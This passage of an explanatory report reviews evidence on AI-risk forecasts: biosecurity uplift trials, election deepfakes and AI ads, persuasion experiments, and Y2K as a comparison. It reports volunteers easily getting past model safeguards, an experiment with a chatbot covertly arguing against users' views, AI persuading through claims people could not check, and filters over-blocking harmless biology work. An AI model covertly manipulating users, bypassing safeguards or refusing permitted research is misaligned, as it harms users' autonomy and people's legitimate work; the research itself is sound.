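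Novices with AI were reported to be 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was a little over 17%, compared with about 5% without AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. This effect is statistically significant and still far larger than any in the laboratory trial. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%. The comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

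AI made no difference on one long virology task, where novices without it scored 58.2% and novices with it scored 53.4%. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so AI had nothing left to find. They had also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, much of the help AI gave novices elsewhere came from finding and explaining published work.

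On most of the tests, the models did better alone than the novices did with them. About 90% of the volunteers with AI reported no difficulty getting past its safeguards. The main weakness is the small sample, since ten volunteers produced the answers to most of the short questions. Volunteers also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

### Why tests and laboratory work diverge

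The models were much the same in both studies, so the difference must come mostly from what people had to do with them. The writer of a test question has already noticed the problem, picked out the facts that matter and described them in the right words. A beginner in a laboratory may have only a flask of cells that look wrong. A virologist would notice a bad answer, but Hong and colleagues argue that a novice may not, or may not know what to ask.

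Mistakes also compound in laboratory work. Suppose a procedure has five steps and a novice with AI gets each one right 80% of the time. The novice would average 80% on a test of five such questions, but if one failed step ruins the procedure, the chance of completing it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. In practice people can try again, but each attempt takes time, and the trial lasted only eight weeks.

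Some skills are also hard to learn from text because they depend on what biologists call tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and by watching others. Judging by eye whether cells are healthy is one example. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

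For months, the usual explanation of the null result was that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Two later pieces of work by SecureBio staff cast doubt on this. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with RAND researchers to re-examine the trial's chat logs and notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and then a method of joining them, both of which can be done entirely at a computer.

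The trial's original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces, but many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of which were correct. Only 12 of the 56 made the right product, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. According to participants' notebooks, however, 27 people in the AI group used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

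The people who chose correctly were probably more careful, so the other 31 might not have done as well in the lab even with good advice. Even so, about half of the people who tried the DNA task failed before reaching the steps that needed hands-on skill, often because of bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

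*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience does little to prevent misuse. One result from the trial by Hong and colleagues supports this. They had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because it is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the people without AI managed it.

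The gap between tests and laboratory work also affects how well a test score measures danger. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far the tests are from estimating real-world risk. They are quite far from it if a model can outscore most virologists while only four of the 77 beginners using it finish the laboratory work.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

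The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, with median success rates of 30% without AI and 40% with it, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, but even they expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

The institute also asked respondents for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell by about a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%, although respondents' forecasts for the AI group had been off by a factor of five. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. A revision this small in the median is reasonable if they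 thought most of the risk came from accidents, trained people or later models, none of which the trial had tested.

They also gave higher estimates of the risk for hypothetical repeats with newer models in which more participants succeeded. The median was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants did. They didn't expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. The 7% may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues say newer models no longer make certain mistakes.

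In another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median rose to 1.5% assuming AI had gained several abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A fivefold increase is a lot to infer from such abilities, and the laboratory trial makes it harder to justify for beginners. It may still be right for trained biologists, who can tell good advice from bad.

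### Trained biologists and the models of 2026

Anthropic's tests in 2026 focused largely on people with training. The company now separates two levels of danger. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher level, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more harm than COVID-19, and better-resourced groups such as a team with expert backing.

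Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, describes two trials in which biologists with doctorates used a version of the model without its safeguards. In one, they tried to write a complete laboratory protocol for making a difficult virus already described in print. In the other, they devised scenarios for a biological catastrophe. The protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People did better with the newer model, but these figures don't measure how much either model added to the internet alone.

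In the scenario trial, no participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, although experts could consistently write largely feasible ones. Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists probe the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, meaning it was about as good as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic had decided that a median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1. It wrote that it was hard to be confident either way, and applied the strong safeguards.

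By autumn 2026, Anthropic was more willing to commit to a judgment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. With some uncertainty, it did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same two conclusions three weeks later.

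Mythos 5.2, released in November, did somewhat better again. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the test results from its system card. In one exercise on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made what Anthropic calls "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

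These are estimates by graders and participants rather than a measured comparison with people who worked without the model, so they are weaker evidence of uplift than the Active Site trial. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but doubted that this kind of testing would give advance notice of a sudden jump.

Anthropic has loosened its safeguards as well as tightened them. In August 2026, it changed Fable 5's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too much harmless work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still refused virology and toxicology work that could be used for good or harm. Scientists can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser restrictions, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a verification programme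 for them.

In September, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). There were five cases (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). They do not prove that anyone intended to build a weapon, but they involved scientists, whom the trials with novices did not cover. Hong and colleagues tested beginners in the lab, while Anthropic tested trained biologists on paper rather than in the lab.

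### Did Amodei's claim hold?

Amodei warned that by July 2026, AI models without safeguards might supply all the missing knowledge for a large biological attack. Evidence is available from the start and end of the final year of that period.

In the summer of 2025, unfiltered models gave the Active Site participants wrong advice about which pieces of DNA to use. Amodei had expected models to supply this kind of knowledge, but they did not do so reliably, even for a simplified exercise with a harmless virus. The newspapers' version of his prediction, that AI could be used to create biological weapons in as little as two years, looks even less accurate, since 73 of the 77 people with AI failed to complete the exercise.

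By April 2026 the models were much better, but trained biologists using a model without safeguards still could not write a complete protocol for a difficult virus. On the published evidence, models had not filled in "all the missing pieces" by the end of the period.

The weaker claim, that models would give real help with such weapons, has held up much better. Anthropic could not rule this out for a model it released in May 2025. In September 2026, about six weeks after the period closed, it judged that its best model did give such help to people with basic training, which was close for a forecast made three years earlier. But Anthropic is Amodei's own company, and it relied heavily on the opinions of experts it had chosen. An independent repeat of the laboratory trial with models from 2026 would be a better test, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a trial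 as future work.

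## What did AI-generated fakes do in the 2024 elections and since?

Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024, so people could check the warnings about deepfakes sooner than those about biological weapons. In the best-known case, thousands of voters received a recorded phone call in January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It encouraged them to skip the election, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

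Steven Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the calls. He had allegedly hired a magician to make the recording, according to NHPR's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024). Kramer said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI, not change the result.

In May 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, proposed fining Kramer $6 million over the calls. It was the agency's first proposed fine involving generative AI, and Kramer also faced more than two dozen criminal charges, as Fortune (2024) reported. Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, agreed in August to pay $1 million, according to WBUR (2024). In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) that September, the FCC imposed the full $6 million on Kramer for breaking the Truth in Caller ID Act, an older law against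 misleading people about where a call comes from. That law would have applied just as well to a human impersonator. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all the criminal charges in June 2025.

Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call. Biden won the primary easily, although his supporters had to write his name on the ballot.

### Seventy-eight cases

Kapoor and Narayanan had argued before 2024 that AI would not cause a wave of political misinformation. Late in 2024 they checked, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They judged whether each case was meant to deceive and, if it was, estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

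They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to be trying to improve their campaign material rather than mislead voters. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to read out typed messages. Journalists in Venezuela used AI avatars to present news that might have provoked the government. But the 39 cases also include chatbots that gave voters wrong answers about elections. Those errors were unintended but could still mislead people, so the finding that half the cases were not deceptive is better evidence about motives than about harm.

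The essay estimates that the other 39 could each have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, by hiring a voice actor, a video editor or someone skilled with Photoshop. One supposed deepfake was a video with a hired actor. Four of the 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception worldwide.

Other fakes were made without AI. Somebody slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her seem to slur her words. In India, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan call these cheap fakes. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found them seven times as often as AI-generated content in its collection of false claims about the US election. In Bangladesh they were more than twenty times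 as common as deepfakes.

From this, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the cost of making false content was never the main obstacle. Somebody still has to get it in front of people, and AI does not make that cheaper. The people most likely to accept a false story already agree with its message, so they care little about how realistic it looks. More fakes would then mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. Kapoor and Narayanan say this may apply best to polarised countries where the main parties are equally able to reach voters.

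They were testing their own prediction, and both the sorting and the cost estimates were their own judgements. The cost argument is convincing for the robocall, which used a single recording. It would be much weaker for thousands of separate phone conversations in which the caller could answer questions, because without AI a campaign would have to pay people for every hour of calls.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, also studied the 2024 elections and found little measurable effect on their results.

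### What a list of cases leaves out

A database like WIRED's contains only the fakes that somebody noticed and reported. It will miss most of what people forward in private messages, as well as the fakes nobody recognised, which may be the most convincing. Kapoor and Narayanan were surprised by how few cases there were, and accept that the database may have many gaps. They point out that a separate list kept by the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, had only 133 entries, although it started in September 2023. That is some reassurance, but both lists depend on cases becoming public, so they could easily miss the same fakes.

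Lists of cases and estimates of production costs can't show how many votes fakes changed. That would be hard to measure even with a proper experiment. Suppose researchers showed a fake to a random half of a large group of voters in an evenly split race, and then learned how everybody voted. They would need about 39,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift in either direction, with the usual 5% limit on false positives. A one-point shift is enough to decide many elections. The finding that no deepfake visibly decided a 2024 election is therefore good evidence against very large effects, but little evidence against small ones.

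The intent behind an image is also a poor guide to its influence. In Indonesia, the campaign of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, used AI-generated cartoons that made him look lovable, and he won the presidency. Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as ordinary propaganda that would have cost very little without AI, and they are probably right about the cost. But voters saw a lot of it, and if any AI-generated images affected an election in 2024, these are more likely to have done so than the fakes journalists were looking for.

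### Harms that do not depend on votes

The essay separates political misinformation from two other dangers it treats as real, one of which is sexual images of people who never agreed to them. Women in politics are frequent targets. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, reported finding sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of whom were women. Such an image can humiliate its target or discourage other women from standing for office, even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Studies of whether voters were fooled do not measure these harms.

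Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Harris at an airport near Detroit was AI-generated. A list of deepfakes would not include this incident, because the photograph was real. Researchers would struggle to measure how often this tactic works, because they would need to know which denials people believed and what those people would have thought otherwise.

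At the end of 2024, there was little evidence to support some advocates' warnings that deepfakes would decide elections, but a good deal to support others' warnings that they would be used to abuse women. Precautions may have helped limit the harm to elections. Google and OpenAI, for example, stopped their chatbots from answering many questions about the US election.

### The 2026 midterms

AI-generated political advertising was no longer rare in the United States by 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by 4 September, and $80 million had been spent on showing them (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). By mid-October it had found 220 ads, and spending had reached $137 million, according to Greenwood (2026), *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated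 Ads*. The final total was $187 million, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That is more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 cycle, which must have been only about $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for 90% of the ads.

More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer telling viewers that AI was used, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws.

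These totals include ads that used AI for only part of the work, such as generating a landscape, which deceives nobody, so they are not counts of deepfakes. But some of the ads were plainly misleading. In *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, Tuquero (2026) describes several ads from a conservative nonprofit that distorted the words and positions of Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Talarico won, although opponents made deepfakes of him more often than of almost any other candidate that year.

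The usual verdict is the headline of Javaid's report for NPR, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli made a more detailed case in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Republicans did nearly all the spending and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

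This is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of the ads. Republicans might have lost by more without them. If the ads had persuaded people before pollsters called, the effect would already have been in the polls and would not have shown up as a late swing. The election results also don't show whether an AI-generated ad works better or worse than an ordinary ad bought with the same money. But they make it unlikely that the ads had an effect large enough to rescue a party from a bad year.

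So part of the 2024 verdict no longer holds. Kapoor and Narayanan could fit every known case in the world into one short essay, but that revealed very little about how common such material would be two years later. Few voters in 2024 saw the kind of advertisement that worried Senator Klobuchar, but by 2026 such advertisements were a normal part of American campaigning. She had given no date, so their rarity in 2024 could not refute her. The World Economic Forum's two-year period ended in January 2026, before most of this spending.

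Nobody has yet shown that AI-generated fakes changed an election result, although nobody has measured their effect any better than in 2024. The midterms also fit the argument about distribution fairly well. AI-generated ads became common when well-funded groups paid to show them, and AI had not made showing them cheaper.

Foreign governments have had less success at reaching people. OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used its models, published in 2024, covered five campaigns. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI can only report the campaigns it catches, so these may be the clumsier ones.

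### From fakes to arguments

A deepfake gives people false evidence, but a chatbot can try to change someone's mind through argument and may say nothing false. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A rule that requires labels on fake videos does not address persuasive chatbots. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in October 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

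Early evidence on AI persuasion was mixed. According to Tadepalli, a 2025 analysis combining seven studies found AI about as persuasive as people on average. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found, in experiments with British participants, that an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a single message it had written. It also found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one model remained a month later.

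Researchers also tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during real campaigns, before the 2024 election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). In March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le reported two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, was the least.

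The strongest evidence for Altman's prediction is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026). Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a person arguing for it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

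The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They ran a tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also hired 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

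| People who argued against the AI | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

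The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner's claims were false. This is a reason to worry about chatbots even if nobody uses them to forge videos, because persuading people is easier when claims don't have to be accurate.

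A last experiment tested behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either the AI or a fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

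### Getting people to listen

Unlike participants in an experiment, most voters have not agreed to read what a chatbot writes. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how some campaigns let AI hold text conversations with voters during the midterms, sometimes to persuade them. One campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the people it contacted, and Tadepalli notes that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is two or three people for every thousand contacted.

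If everyone who replied had been moved by the full 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the campaign would have shifted opinion by 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points, averaged over all the voters contacted. If the effect then faded as it did in the experiment, about 0.03 points would remain some months later. The real figure could be higher if a campaign contacted people repeatedly or just before they voted, and lower if those who replied already supported the candidate.

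A chatbot that people already use for other things does not have this problem, since it could slip an argument into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

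Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation.

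The two results are consistent with each other. Hackenburg and colleagues' results support the forecast about capability. AI can now out-argue very skilled people in a text conversation that both sides have agreed to have, so the first half of Altman's prediction came true within three years. They did not test the forecast that AI would swing elections, and they point out that 14 minutes of a voter's attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. Velez and colleagues' results support the sceptics, who had said that reaching people was the difficult part.

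The sceptics' case is weaker for chatbots that people choose to consult. The covert chatbot could argue only when its users raised the policy, so the small effect may partly reflect how seldom they did. Someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for openly starts a conversation about politics, without a campaign having to reach them, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. Even the covert effect could matter if a chatbot company built it into a product that most voters use, since a campaign that sends text messages has no such access. In an evenly divided electorate, moving one voter in a hundred from one side to the other changes the margin by two points, though changing someone's opinion on one economic policy is very different from changing their vote.

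## Were the warnings wrong, early or heeded?

When a predicted harm does not appear, the prediction may have been false, it may have been premature, or people may have taken precautions that worked. If the prediction was false, a rule based on it has lost its justification. If the rule prevented the harm, repealing it could bring the harm about. The absence of harm is consistent with all three explanations, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

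The best evidence comes from a place where nobody took the precaution. If the hydrologist's town stayed dry behind its sandbags and a similar town downstream flooded without them, the sandbags probably mattered. Near misses and later events also help.

| Explanation | Places or models without the precaution | Near misses | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim was false | No harm there either | Few, and minor on inspection | Still no harm as the supposed cause grows |
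| The claim was premature | No harm yet | More frequent or more serious over time | The harm appears |
| Precautions worked | Harm there | Serious ones that somebody caught | Harm returns if people drop the precautions |

All this evidence can mislead. A place without safeguards may have avoided the harm because it was less exposed, or because someone else's safeguards protected it. Forecasters can also keep saying that a harm is still on its way unless they have named a date. A forecast that a harm will come within two years is wrong if it takes four, even though the danger was real.

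### The Y2K date bug

Many computer programs written in the 1960s and later stored only the last two digits of a year, because storage was expensive. Such a program could read 2000 as 1900 and reject a new bank card as a century out of date. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs during the 1990s, and 1 January 2000 passed with no serious disruption. Many people decided that the problem, known as Y2K, had been a myth or a scam.

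Y2K is the standard example of the preparedness paradox, in which precautions that work make it look as if the danger was never real. Thomas (2017) argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that the danger was real. He had led international Y2K work at the consulting firm Deloitte, so he had a stake in the answer, but much of his evidence does not depend on his opinion. Engineers could test for the fault before 2000 by setting a computer's clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried this in 1998, the reactor's computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. When Chrysler tried it at a car factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. The British defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to fire.

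The people fixing the Y2K bug missed some faults. A computer system used by nine British hospitals began miscalculating pregnant women's ages in January 2000, after working correctly for a decade. More than 150 women received wrong test results, and the hospitals told some women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome that they needed no further tests.

These cases prove that individual faults were real, but they do not show what all the faults together would have done if nobody had looked for them in advance, since engineers would have fixed many within hours.

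The most frightening Y2K predictions were plainly wrong. They concerned chips built into lifts, power stations and factory equipment, which nobody could repair without replacing the device. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), projections in late 1998 and early 1999 had 2% to 3% of these chips failing, but tests late in 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. The committee still judged that the roughly $100 billion spent in the United States was necessary, given the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999.

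### Countries and firms that spent little

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 1999, before the outcome was known, that most of the Y2K work was unnecessary. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he points to places that did much less to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many schools and small businesses that had done little.

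Quiggin also made an argument that people could have checked before 1 January 2000. Many organisations' financial year 2000 began during 1999, and the consultants Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999. On that estimate, 2000 would bring about twice as many failures as 1999. Nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. He concluded that most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, except where a system had to run without interruption.

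The opposing side answered that the comparison was unfair. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored to coordinate the work, compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had. Adjusted spending ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and countries that depended more on computers generally spent more. Thomas reproduces some of the center's figures, which use telephone lines as a rough stand-in for computer systems. In 1999 the United States spent about $195 per line and Italy about $97, so by this measure Italy had still done about half as much. An often-quoted figure of £1.6 million for the Italian government covered only the running costs of its coordinating office, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*.

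Late starters also paid less for the same work. In 1996, repairs cost an estimated $1 to $2 for each line of code in a large business system, but automated tools eventually cut this to a few pennies. Early starters had found out which kinds of equipment were at risk, so others did not have to test everything again. The Senate committee added that multinational companies had fixed systems in the countries where they operated, and that many organisations had extra staff ready or switched to manual operation on the night. It also doubted some reports of a trouble-free night. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

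Quiggin replies that if late starters could copy the work of others so cheaply, Australia should have done the same. That is a good argument about Australia, but not everyone could have done this, because somebody had to build the tools first. The comparison with Italy therefore shows that many organisations could have spent less or started later, but not that the world could have skipped the repairs. The evidence from small businesses supports Quiggin more strongly, because most of them seem to have dealt with their problems as they arose.

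Even IDC, the data firm whose figures the center used, thought there had been waste. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that IDC put the worldwide cost of exaggerating the bug at $70 billion. The chairman of New Zealand's Y2K commission rejected the estimate, saying it relied on countries such as Russia and Vietnam that were much less dependent on technology.

Large American companies that spent more on Y2K had higher stock market values, and the pattern outlasted the technology crash of 2000 to 2002. *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology* (2006) suggests that the upgrades may have prepared firms for new kinds of online business. If so, the money was well spent for a reason unrelated to the bug, and the higher values are not evidence that the danger was real.

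In *Y2K*, Quiggin looked back after 25 years and found that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that almost no peer-reviewed research had weighed the costs against the benefits. The evidence suggests that the faults in business software were real and people fixed them, while the fear about embedded chips was mostly false. Nobody can say the warnings came too early, because the date was never in doubt. That fixed date made Y2K easier to judge than most forecasts about AI, yet people still disagree about it.

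### The 2024 elections

After the 2024 elections, some commentators credited precautions for the small part deepfakes played. In *AI and the 2024 Election Part III*, R Street, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, credits public awareness, the limits that technology companies put on their tools, and better detection of fakes. Frazier (2025) mostly credits the companies in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, written for the legal website Lawfare. Frazier wants governments to make the companies' voluntary measures compulsory, partly because future chief executives may drop them, while R Street advises states to think carefully before passing more laws.

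State laws are the easiest precaution to test because only some states had them. Twenty states restricted deceptive AI content in elections by the end of 2024, 15 of them under laws passed that year. R Street found no documented case of enforcement and no clear evidence that unlabelled deepfakes were rarer in those states. In Indiana, the campaign of Mike Braun, who became governor, broadcast an altered image of his opponent without the label that a new state law required. The campaign later added the label and paid no penalty. These findings give no good reason to credit the laws with the scarcity of deepfakes, but there were so few known fakes anywhere that a comparison between states could easily have missed a modest effect.

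Frazier's case for the companies rests on their own reports. Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of conversations with Claude touched on elections, and that only a small proportion of people seeking election information tried to break its rules. Those figures leave out people who used other tools or never tried because they expected a refusal. The timing also weakens the case for some of the measures. Anthropic tightened its election rules nearly halfway through 2024 and first used its new monitoring tool for the American election, after many countries had already voted. Those earlier elections also passed without a decisive deepfake, although Anthropic's older rules already banned election interference. Frazier concedes that the companies' steps were "not necessarily sufficient".

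The claim that public awareness limited the harm from deepfakes relies on examples. In August 2024 Donald Trump posted fake images of Taylor Swift and her fans endorsing him. Internet users and journalists quickly challenged them, and Swift soon endorsed Kamala Harris, saying the fakes had contributed to her decision to announce her vote. In October, officials in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, quickly exposed a fake video of an election worker destroying ballots. These corrections do not show that voters who had never heard of deepfakes would have believed the fakes. Newspapers and officials had warned nearly everyone, so there was no unwarned electorate for comparison. Researchers could get closer to an answer by warning a random half of a group and then showing everyone in it the same fakes.

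Other evidence suggests that precautions were not the main reason the predicted harm to elections did not appear. Limits on AI tools could not have stopped fakes made without AI, which Kapoor and Narayanan found to be much more common, and no one has shown that those fakes decided an election either. By 2026, AI-generated advertisements were common in American campaigns and most AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer, but there was still no sign of a large effect on results.

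The precautions may have contributed to the quiet outcome of 2024, but the evidence does not support giving them most of the credit. The prediction that deepfakes would have large effects on elections looks wrong so far, and the prediction that voters would see many of them was premature. Small effects remain possible, and no one has measured whether the precautions reduced them.

### Biological weapons

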